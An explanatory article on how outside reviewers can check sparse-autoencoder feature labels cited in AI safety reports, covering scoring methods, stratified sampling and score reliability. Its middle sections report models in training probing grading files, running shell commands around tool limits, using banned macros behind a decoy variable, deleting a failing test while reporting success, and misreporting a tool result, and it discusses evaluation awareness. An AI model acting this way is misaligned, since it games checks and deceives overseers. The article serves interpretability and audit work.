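# How an outside reviewer can check feature labels without seeing the activating examples

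## What is a feature label, and what do activating examples normally prove about it?

A feature label is a short piece of text, often only a few words, that describes what one component of a language model's internal activity responds to. AI developers use these labels as evidence in their safety reports. For example, if a component labeled "strategic manipulation" is active while a model writes an answer, the developer may cite that activity as a sign of how the model arrived at the answer. This evidence is only as reliable as the label. Researchers usually check a label by reading activating examples, which are passages on which the component was active. An outside reviewer, who checks the developer's claims without access to the model, often gets few of these passages or none. How much the reviewer misses depends on how the label was produced and what the passages could have proved.

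### From internal activity to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, and these lists are the model's internal activity. A position in the list, called a neuron, rarely has a single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their working hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a combination of many neurons.

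A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call it the most widely adopted framework for the purpose; the SAE they study turns a list of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. It has two halves. The encoder takes the internal activity x at one token and computes one number for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

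This number is the feature's activation on that token. Zero means that the feature is silent. The decoder then rebuilds the internal activity as a weighted sum of directions, one direction dᵢ for each feature:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights w and d and the constants b and c to reduce both the squared distance between x and x̂ and a penalty on total activation. The penalty makes the result sparse. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The rebuilt activity accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the original, so the features may miss some of what the model computes.

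Nothing in this training attaches words to a feature. An SAE yields numbered directions, and the labels come afterwards.

### From features to labels

To learn what a feature responds to, researchers run the model and its SAE over a large body of text and record the tokens on which the feature has a non-zero activation. A passage containing such a token is an activating example. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used 10 million tokens, split into passages of 256 tokens. In one of their larger SAEs, with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features were never active on this text and 30% were active no more than 200 times, so a feature for a rare concept may have few or no activating examples.

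Common features have too many activating examples to review them all, so researchers have to choose which to look at. Many take the strongest activations. Others draw a stratified sample. Kim and colleagues, for example, divide each feature's examples into four bands of activation strength and take five from each.

The chosen passages go to the explainer, a language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues show it passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. In one of their demonstrations the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the explainer has to describe concisely what they share (they are idioms). A person could also write labels, but not for millions of features. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples tend to be concise and specific but miss much of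 the feature's other activity, while labels written from a wider sample can become too broad to be informative. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses labels written from top examples and presents them as brief anchors for the reader, not as definitive names.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the practice of having one model write labels and then scoring them by how well they predict activations. OpenAI applied the method to neurons, before SAEs became the usual object of study. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active, wrote a short explanation, and then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8.

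### How a scorer tests a label

A scorer is the model or person that judges how well a label predicts a feature's activations, normally on passages the explainer has not seen. Three scores are standard.

In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer receives the label and a passage and predicts each token's activation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose a feature is labeled "the tight end position in American football" and the passage is "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski", with each word counted as one token. If the true activations are 0, 6, 9, 0, 0 and the scorer predicts 0, 8, 8, 0, 0, the correlation is 0.97. If the label were "names of people", the scorer would predict something like 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, and the correlation would be −0.65.

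Detection requires less of the scorer, which reads whole passages and predicts whether each one activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues illustrate it with the same football label and three passages: one about the tight end Rob Gronkowski, one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, and one about eligibility for advertisements. Only the Gronkowski passage activates the feature.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens on which the feature is active. Marking "tight end" is correct, but marking the word "about" in a passage on offensive line coaches is incorrect, even though the passage is about football. Fuzzing therefore catches a label that has the right subject but the wrong words. Kim and colleagues interpret a high detection score with a low fuzzing score as a sign of such a label.

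Guessing would score 0.5 on detection or fuzzing. Both are much cheaper than simulation. EleutherAI, an AI research group that published an early version of these methods in July 2024, put the cost of scoring a million features with a small commercial model at $4,700 for simulation and $125 for either detection or fuzzing. The scores agree only in part, and each has measured weaknesses. One is a tendency to reward broad labels, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces through the literature.

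### Four claims in one label

Precision and sensitivity measure how well a label matches a feature. Precision is the share of the feature's activating examples that fit the label. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature.

Precision and sensitivity can differ for the same label, as in EleutherAI's example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. Its precision is perfect because every activating example fits it, but its sensitivity is low because the feature is inactive on most sentences containing "stop". The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. It has high sensitivity but lower precision, because the "won't stop" examples do not fit it.

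Precision and sensitivity (also called recall) swap values depending on whether the label is used to predict the feature's activations or the feature is used to detect what the label describes. EleutherAI and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) both treat the label as the predictor and the feature's activations as the truth. Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for 300 of the best-scoring GPT-2 labels. With the feature as the detector, these become a sensitivity of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. A reviewer who compares figures from several documents should check which convention each one uses.

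A reader who sees the label "deception" on a feature may take it to mean any of four things:

1. Passages with strong activations are about deception.
2. Passages with weak activations are about deception too.
3. Passages about deception activate the feature.
4. The feature affects the model's behaviour in a way that has to do with deception.

A label's precision can differ sharply between strong and weak activations. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, a convenient case because a program can check whether a token fits the label. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% above an activation of 5. Templeton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, whose strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge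 and whose weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. They worry little about the weaker activations because the strongest have the most effect on what the model does. That is a fair defence of a label when the developer relies on strong activations, but not when a report says only that a feature "was active".

Activating examples do not show a feature's sensitivity, which is how reliably it activates when the concept is present. The Arabic feature did not activate on the prefix "al-", the definite article, but another Arabic feature did. A concept can be spread over several features in this way, so the inactivity of any one of them is poor evidence that the concept is absent. Templeton and colleagues say they found sensitivity harder to measure than precision. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that the activating examples of a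 "harmful requests" feature cannot reveal the harmful requests on which it failed to activate. They also found features with high interpretability scores and low sensitivity.

Testing the claim about behaviour requires an experiment on the running model. Researchers usually use steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction and observing the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. A feature's effect on the output does not always match the texts that activate it this closely. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description covers the texts on which it is active. For safety labels, Templeton and colleagues also distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually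 lying. A feature that is active on stories about liars may play no part in a model's own false statements.

### A toy feature labelled "deception"

Suppose a feature activates only on the word "secretly", and activates more strongly when the surrounding passage is about concealment. Its strongest examples are sentences such as "she secretly copied the client list and told her employer nothing". An explainer that reads the top twenty examples labels the feature "deception", and a person would probably do the same. The counts below are invented but plausible.

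| What is examined | Result |
|---|---|
| The 50 strongest activating examples | 48 are about deception (96%) |
| The other 950 activating examples | 190 are about deception (20%) |
| 200 passages about deception from another source | The feature is active on 12 (6%) |
| The model's answers with the feature's direction subtracted | "Secretly" disappears; false statements are as frequent as before |

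The weak activations come from sentences like "I secretly like this song". The 188 missed passages describe deception using different words, such as "he told the auditor the figures were final, knowing they were not". The label is right about the strongest examples but wrong on the other three counts.

A detection score might reveal none of this. Suppose a scorer is given the 50 strongest examples and 50 random passages that neither activate the feature nor concern deception. If it applies the label without error, it gets 98 of the 100 right. If the activating examples were instead drawn at random from all 1,000, its accuracy would drop to about 62%, which would expose the poor precision. The test would still miss the poor sensitivity, because random passages are so rarely about deception. If one passage in a thousand is, the chance of finding at least one among 50 random passages is about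 5%. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001", since the random passages in the simulation test would almost never contain "2001".

Published cases resemble this one. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the label did not activate it. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" with the label "belt". The label did well on natural examples, because the strongly activating passages contained the word "belt", but it failed when a language model wrote new texts about belts. For this reason, *FADE* scores these separately, with two measures for natural examples, one for newly written texts and one for steering.

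### What the reviewer loses without the examples

Activating examples are good evidence about a label's precision. A random sample from every activation level supports a claim about the whole range, while a handful of the strongest examples supports a claim only about strong activations. If the developer withholds the examples, a reviewer can't check either claim by reading them.

Without the activating examples, the reviewer also has no basis for thinking of a better label. Anyone who reads ten examples of the toy feature will notice that "secretly" occurs in all of them, and can then ask whether the word alone is enough to activate the feature. A reviewer who sees only the label "deception" has no reason to test that word. The reviewer also can't compute the standard scores, because simulation, detection and fuzzing all need passages with known activations. The reviewer may still receive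 a score, but has to trust the passages, the scorer and the prompt that produced it.

Not seeing the examples matters less for claims about sensitivity and the effect on behaviour, because the examples would not have settled them. Testing those claims requires the feature's activations on new text, or control over the model while it runs, and the developer has both.

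## What do safety reports show for their labels, and why are examples withheld?

Anthropic's system cards, its reports on how it tested each new model, include some activating examples. These are only the strongest examples for features that Anthropic selected, so a reader can use them to check those features' labels only at strong activations.

### The monitoring pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview

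The way labels enter a safety investigation is easiest to follow in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used it to search transcripts from post-training. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and a grader, which is a program or another model, scores the results. A transcript is the record of one attempt. The search had four steps:

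1. Anthropic listed concepts to look for, including reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ mainly in whether a concept is present, and Anthropic used them to find the matching SAE features. Researchers added other features that they had noticed while reading transcripts.
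2. At intervals, Anthropic sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation on each one. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a reference collection that shows what is normal for the feature.
3. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. Anthropic removed clusters in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
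4. Anthropic filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst of them.

The threshold in step 2 is relative, so a flag does not always mean a strong activation. If a feature is active in fewer than 1 in 100 calibration transcripts, its 99th percentile is zero, and a weak activation on a single token could be enough to flag a transcript. Accidental flags also become more common as the number of features grows. Anthropic does not give that number, but with 50 independent features, for example, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would pass the threshold on at least one. A flag is therefore weak evidence, and the later steps have to separate real cases from accidental ones.

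The clusters removed in step 3 are cases where a feature for, say, deception was highly active although the model was deceiving nobody. Their share of all flagged transcripts would roughly measure how often the label misleads in practice, but Anthropic does not report it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model on which the company ran a smaller version of the pipeline, has a similar gap. It reports that one class of evaluation-awareness features was active "for non-spurious reasons" on about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, but it does not give the number of spurious activations. Without that number, a reader can't tell how often the label was right when these features were active.

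### What the figures contain

Anthropic describes three transcripts that the Mythos Preview pipeline found, "out of many more". In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the filesystem for files about how its task would be scored. In another, the model decided that its browser tools were not enough, opened the application finder and ran shell commands from there. The active features had labels about stealthy investigation and bypassing security. In the third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this.

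Each figure shows an excerpt from the transcript alongside a display of the features. For each feature, the display lists the top-activating examples from a dataset and the top logit effects, which are the output tokens that the feature's direction most directly makes more likely. A reviewer can use logit effects without seeing anyone's text, because they come from the model's weights. However, they show only the feature's direct effect on the next token and miss anything it does through later layers.

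Anthropic's interpretations often need more evidence than these displays provide. The company inferred from the "guilt and shame" feature that the model represented its workaround as morally wrong, and warned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions. If the feature were also active, but less strongly, on ordinary regret over a failed step, the top examples would look the same but the inference would no longer follow.

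Elsewhere, Anthropic draws a conclusion from inactive features. Researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, and it wrote a search query so broad that the results included the answer to its task. No concerning features were active when it wrote the query, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the exposure was accidental. That inference depends on the features' sensitivity, which activating examples can't show.

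The Opus 4.6 card describes a case in which Anthropic tested an explanation suggested by feature labels. A tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive. Anthropic traced which features had influenced the answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. The deception features became active only after the model had written the number. The labels may have been accurate, since the model's report to the user was false, but they did not explain why the model gave that report.

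### The "fake or suspicious content" feature

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 bases a broader conclusion partly on one feature label. To see how post-training had changed the model internally, Anthropic ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same datasets and ranked SAE features by how much their average activation per token had increased. On a dataset of synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, the feature that increased most was number 462980, labeled "fake or suspicious content". It also ranked first on a test about research sabotage, third on one about financial crimes and fifth on one about blackmail.

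A person wrote this label. Anthropic labeled most features with an automated pipeline, then overwrote some of those labels by hand and marked the new ones with an asterisk. Of the 40 entries in the rankings for the four misalignment tests, 13 have an asterisk, and they belong to five features. The replacements may well be better, but Anthropic does not print the original labels, and a reader can't tell whether the person who wrote a new label already knew that the feature had risen on the honeypots.

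For this feature, the reader sees selected examples from an open-source dataset that strongly activate it, and output tokens such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Anthropic adds that the feature is strongly active around false statements and fabricated terms. This feature and similar ones for fictional and machine-generated text support the conclusion that the model's internal representation of test scenarios as artificial grew stronger during training. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is less safe than it appears in testing.

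The label could also fit a feature that responds to fraud. Some of the honeypots tempt the model to falsify records or delete evidence, so their content is suspicious whether or not the scenario is real. A fraud feature would be active on them too, and training could have made the model more alert to fraud. The strongest examples, as Anthropic describes them, fit both readings. Other evidence for Anthropic's reading includes that the features for fictional and machine-generated text rose, and that when researchers suppressed the feature, the model was less likely to mention being tested. A reviewer could separate the two readings by comparing the feature's activations on real accounts of fraud with those on obviously staged scenarios that involve no fraud.

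Anthropic also uses the displays to argue against an alternative explanation that it raises for its results. The directions it suppressed might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing them would make the model behave worse simply by weakening its ethical behaviour. Anthropic considers this less likely, partly because it sees no link to ethics in the feature displays. This is weak evidence, because the displays show selected strong examples and a secondary meaning would be more likely to appear among the weaker activations. Anthropic is more cautious about finding no features for deception or secrecy in its analysis of changes during training, and says that their absence is not conclusive.

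### When text descriptions find something that no feature label does

In the 2026 cards, Anthropic supplements feature labels with text from an activation verbalizer. This is a language model that takes the internal activity at a single token as input and writes a description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how they train one. The verbalizer turns the internal activity h into a text z, and a second model, the reconstructor R, tries to recover h from the text alone. Training reduces the average value of

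‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description does well if it carries enough information to rebuild the activity. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance.

This formula does not require the description to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizers confabulate. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a verbalizer might wrongly describe the text as mentioning a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. A verbalizer writes a new description for every token, so, unlike a feature, it has no fixed label to compare with a set of activating examples. The reviewer has to compare the descriptions with the transcript instead.

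Verbalizers and features gave different results in two Mythos Preview transcripts. In the first, the model used macros in a task that prohibited macros and scripts, and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its script. In the second, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never mentioned a grader in either transcript, but the verbalizer's descriptions did, on about 10% of the tokens in the second. A feature related to "self-aware rule breaking" and features for illegal or harmful actions were also active in that transcript, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. It leaned toward trusting the verbalizer because the signal appeared on so many tokens, and suspected a limitation of the SAE, perhaps that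 it was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

That explanation is plausible, but the second transcript is not a clean test of it, because the instructions told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass. Verbalizers tend to get the theme of a text right even when they invent the details, so some of the descriptions of grading could have come from the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompt made grading fairly obvious and says it did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behavior.

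Two months later, Anthropic reported a similar failure in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. It tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs and could not. This time it suggested that the features may not exist in its SAEs, or that its procedure for interpreting features may be inadequate. No number of activating examples will help a reviewer find a feature the SAE never learned. But a fuller set of examples could reveal a feature that exists under a poor label, which a search of the labels for "grader" would miss.

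For these models, Anthropic monitored training with probes, which are detectors that researchers train for concepts chosen in advance. Each probe is named after its concept, so no explainer has to write a label, but the name can still describe inaccurately what the probe detects. In a result Anthropic calls unexpected, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model had found the reference solution to its coding task and used it without telling the user.

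### Why a developer might withhold examples

Anthropic does not explain alongside its figures why it prints so few examples. The reasons in this table are inferences, but published facts make each one plausible.

| Possible reason | What Anthropic documents | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Training data for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 include data from users who opted in | Activating examples contain some of it |
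| Other parties' confidential text | The same training data include non-public data from third parties | Contracts prevent Anthropic from printing it |
| Hazardous text | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws | Examples for features about malware could help attackers |
| Trade secrets | Anthropic calls its training data proprietary, and one printed prompt has a placeholder where an internal tool's name would be | Examples would reveal training tasks and how graders score them |
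| Length | Anthropic presents "a few examples (out of many more)" | Space determined the number |

The Opus 4.6 card documents one explicit restriction, though it applies to transcripts, not feature examples. Andon Labs, an outside tester, shared its transcripts with Anthropic on the condition that the company use them only to diagnose the behaviours they had revealed. A developer that holds transcripts on such terms can't share them with a reviewer.

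Publishing material can also affect later models, which may train on it. Earlier Claude models sometimes referred to instructions from a fictional company in a published experiment, and Anthropic believes they had trained on transcripts released with that experiment. A developer might withhold test transcripts to avoid repeating this, although Anthropic does not give this as a reason.

Length is the weakest of these reasons for withholding examples. Sonnet 4.5's feature numbers go above one million, and 20 passages of 32 tokens for each of a million features would come to 640 million tokens. But no one needs all of them. The same number of passages for each of 50 features that a report relies on would come to 32,000 tokens, which would fit in an appendix or a data file. The other reasons depend on a passage's source and content. None of them justifies printing a feature's strongest examples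 instead of a random sample from the same source, and for a feature about malware, the strongest examples may be the most dangerous.

### Examples that a developer could still show

Publishing examples from public text raises the fewest objections. Anthropic has already published strongly activating examples from an open-source dataset for Sonnet 4.5, and a random sample from that dataset at every activation level would not expose any users or training tasks. But public web pages have little in common with a transcript of a model running shell commands, so a label could be accurate on the web pages and wrong on the transcripts that the safety report is about.

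Publishing the contrastive pairs would show a reviewer what Anthropic counted as "deception" when it chose the feature. Anthropic's pipeline generates the pairs automatically, so they need not contain anyone's data. Anthropic has already published such contrasts for its probes of grader awareness. One compares "The Assistant is writing code:" with versions that add a mention of training or grading. A reader can see from this that the probes might respond to any mention of being graded, including one in the user's instructions.

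A developer could publish short excerpts from the transcripts around the token where the feature is active, with names and secrets replaced. It would have to measure the feature's activation again on the edited text, because the replaced words may have activated it. If even a short excerpt is too sensitive, the developer could report how many flagged transcripts it removed for each feature and why. A reviewer would need private access to any text that is unsafe to publish in any form.

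## How many examples, from which activation levels, should a reviewer ask for?

A reviewer can estimate a label's precision without reading any of the developer's text. The developer draws a random sample of activating examples on its own systems, a judge compares each one with the label, and the reviewer receives only the number that fit. The sample has to include weak activations, and the reviewer has to know how common activations of each strength are, for the result to describe the whole feature.

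### How the request works

The reviewer asks for a stratified sample, which means a separate random sample from each band of activation strength:

1. The reviewer lists the features to check, with the exact wording of each label.
2. The reviewer names the corpus, which is the body of text to search, and says what counts as one example. A workable unit is a passage of 32 tokens, counted once at its highest activation.
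3. The reviewer sets the bands, for instance five equal steps between zero and the feature's highest activation in the corpus.
4. The reviewer sets the number of examples per band and a random seed, a number that determines which examples the sampling program picks.
5. The developer draws the sample and reports what share of all activating examples falls in each band.
6. A judge, ideally not one that the developer alone chose, marks each example as fitting the label or not, without seeing its activation.
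7. The developer returns the number of fitting examples in each band.

If the reviewer doesn't supply the random seed, the developer could draw many samples and return the best one. If half of a band's examples fit the label and the developer draws 20 samples of 40 examples each, about 65% of the examples in the best sample would typically fit. The seed prevents this only if the developer fixed the corpus before learning the seed, which it can prove with a commitment.

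The choice of corpus affects how many examples are available. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the share of features active no more than 200 times fell from 30% to 15%. If a band holds fewer examples than the reviewer requested, the judge should mark all of them and the developer should report how many there were.

### From counts to a precision

Suppose the developer draws 40 examples from each of five bands and returns these invented figures:

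| Band | Examples that fit, out of 40 | Precision in the band | Share of all activating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 38 | 95% | 1% |
| Strong | 30 | 75% | 2% |
| Middle | 18 | 45% | 7% |
| Weak | 9 | 22.5% | 20% |
| Weakest | 5 | 12.5% | 70% |

To get the overall precision P, the reviewer multiplies each band's precision p by the band's share W of all activating examples and adds up the results:

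P = Σ W·p = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.07 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.225 + 0.70 × 0.125 ≈ 0.19

About 19% of the feature's activating examples fit the label, although 95% of the strongest ones do. If each band held a fifth of the examples, the same counts would give 50%. The reviewer therefore needs each band's share of the examples as well as the counts.

A 95% confidence interval, with n examples per band, is approximately

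P ± 1.96 × √( Σ W²·p(1 − p)/n )

In this example, the interval is 19% plus or minus 8 percentage points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the weakest band, because it holds 70% of the examples. Tripling that band's sample from 40 to 120 would narrow the margin to 5 points, while tripling the strongest band's sample would change almost nothing. The interval covers only sampling error, so any mistakes by the judge would add further error.

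The formula breaks down when every example in a band fits, because it then gives that band zero uncertainty. If a fraction q of the band's examples do not fit, the chance of drawing 60 examples without a failure is (1 − q)⁶⁰, which is 5% when q is about 0.05. So 60 examples without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5%. In general, n examples without a failure are consistent with a rate up to roughly 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 examples.

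When a safety report cites a single activation, the reviewer should ask which band it falls in, because the label's overall precision may not apply to it. In the example, the label fits fewer than one in four activations in the "weak" band. A developer can legitimately defend a label by stating in advance that it will ignore activations below some threshold, as long as it applies the same threshold throughout its report. In the example, precision would rise to 56% if only the top three bands counted, and to 82% if only the top two did.

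### How labels hold up at weaker activations

The invented figures decline steeply, but the Arabic-script and Golden Gate Bridge features showed the same pattern. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues measured this by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, including the bridge feature, against a written rubric. All the texts with strong activations matched the label well, and texts with weaker activations matched it less well. They picked these features because their meanings were straightforward, so labels for more abstract concepts, such as deception, may fit less well. They also published a larger random set of activations for each feature, which shows that a developer can release more than the strongest examples.

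Their possible explanations for the decline have different consequences for a safety claim. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or a feature might respond strongly to central cases and weakly to related ideas. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which holes to use for particular parts. In either case the label is sound, and a developer only has to treat weak activations with caution. But the SAE may also have separated features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that is easier to see at weak activations. A reviewer can't distinguish between these explanations using counts, because the judge marks related and unrelated ideas alike as not fitting.

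Paulo and colleagues tested whether labels do better on weak activations when the explainer has seen some. They scored labels for more than 500 features on ten examples from each tenth of the activation range. Each tenth holds the same number of examples, so a simple average needs no weights. Labels based on the strongest examples had a median detection score of 0.72, against 0.74 for labels based on examples from the whole range. For fuzzing, the scores were 0.73 and 0.77. These overall differences are small, but the loss at weak activations was larger. It was partly offset because labels based on the strongest examples were better at recognising passages where the feature did not activate.

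In one of their cases, an explainer that was given only the strongest examples produced a label about buffers that separate or protect things. The feature was also active on "film buff" words and on the television character Buffy, and a label that included these raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. In another case, the wider sample led to a worse label. It vaguely described prepositions and articles and scored 0.54, while the label from the strongest examples, about food and leftovers, scored 0.89.

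A low count in the weak bands can therefore mean that a better label exists, but that label may not help the safety claim. For the toy feature that responds to "secretly", the label "the word 'secretly', especially near concealment" would fit far more examples than "deception" does. With that label, however, a developer could no longer cite the feature's activity as evidence of deception.

Some newer methods score a label by how well it predicts activation strength. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect AI-written text using only features with reliable labels. For each feature, they sorted documents into bands by the feature's highest activation in each document, with a separate band for documents on which it did not activate. An explainer wrote a label of at most 20 words from 10 documents across the bands.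 A scorer then used the label to guess the bands of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the guessed and true bands. One version of the detector used only features that scored above 0.7.

This method tests the whole range of activations, unlike a score based on the strongest examples. But a correlation measures how well the scorer orders the examples, not how many of them fit the label. In the worked example, fitting passages are common in the top band and rare in the bottom one, so a scorer that ranked fitting passages above the rest would get much of the order right. The label could therefore score fairly well even though only 19% of the examples fit it, so a reviewer still needs the counts for each band.

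### How much scores vary between samples

Developers are more likely to have an automated score for each label than a set of counts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much such scores depend on arbitrary choices in the scoring procedure. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores on Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. Purity measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that express the label's concept. The researchers changed the corpus, the sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the label one at a time.

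To summarise the results, they computed a reliability coefficient for each score:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes between conditions. Reliability is 1 when every feature keeps its score and 0 when features differ no more than noise would produce, though estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values under 0.5 as poor. The table gives the result for Pythia first and then for Apertus.

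| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (4 versions) | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of passages (5) | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer (2) | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label (4) | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

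Rewording a label barely affected simulation and detection, but a new sample of passages changed the scores so much that reliability was poor for all four. The labels were not the cause. For one Pythia feature, five samples led to almost identical labels, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Results for different corpora are harder to interpret because a feature may fit its label better in one kind of text than in another, but agreement was also poor between two corpora of general web text.

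The rankings of features were just as unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from one sample with the ten from another. For simulation, the overlap was no greater than chance on either model. With about 240 Pythia features in the comparison, two lists of ten would share fewer than one feature on average by chance. Detection was at chance on Apertus and about twice chance on Pythia, though the uncertainty range for Pythia includes chance. Fuzzing did better, at four to six times chance, but on Pythia that is still only about two shared features out of ten. When only the wording of the label changed, two top-ten lists for detection shared about nine features.

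This is a problem for any report that shows the highest-scoring features, because a second sample might have ranked other features highest. A reviewer can ask the developer to select features using one sample and report their scores on another.

The near-zero results for simulation and purity need some caution, because the five samples don't look like ordinary random samples. The average simulation score over about 240 features should be almost the same in each sample, but on Pythia it was 0.52 in one and −0.12 in another, and on Apertus it was 0.46 and −0.13 in the same-numbered samples. Something other than chance seems to have raised or lowered the scores of all features together, and such shifts count as noise in the reliability coefficient. But a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests removing the shift would raise simulation's reliability on Pythia only to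 about 0.1. The shift also can't explain the overlap of the top-ten lists, because it doesn't change the order of features within a sample.

### Why low reliability need not mean noisy scores

The reliability coefficient can be low because the scores are noisy or because the features' true scores are close together. Suppose the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, reliability is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0025) = 0.90. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.02, reliability falls to 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0025) = 0.14, even though the measurement is equally accurate.

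Detection scores were similar across features. Within a single sample, their standard deviation across features was only about 0.05, and the averages for the five samples were nearly equal. The test used ten activating and ten silent passages per feature, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which is about the typical difference between features. Such scores can't rank features, but they can still show that a label is weak. The average score of about 0.6 was not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

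The spread of a label's own scores is more useful than the reliability coefficient for judging whether that label is good enough. If a report relied on only five features, all with good labels, the coefficient could be close to zero even if every score were accurate.

### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check for these scores. The user repeats the scoring several times while varying one element, by default the sample of passages because varying it takes the fewest resources. The scores pass if reliability is at least 0.5 and the overlap between top-ranked features is at least twice what chance would produce. Passing is a minimum condition for comparing scores, but it does not show that the labels are correct.

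They also propose that every report of scores should state five things:

- the corpus, with its name, size and subject matter
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent samples
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist omits the scorer, which van der Ben and colleagues kept the same throughout. A reviewer of safety labels should add the scorer's name and version to the checklist, along with the share of activating examples in each band.

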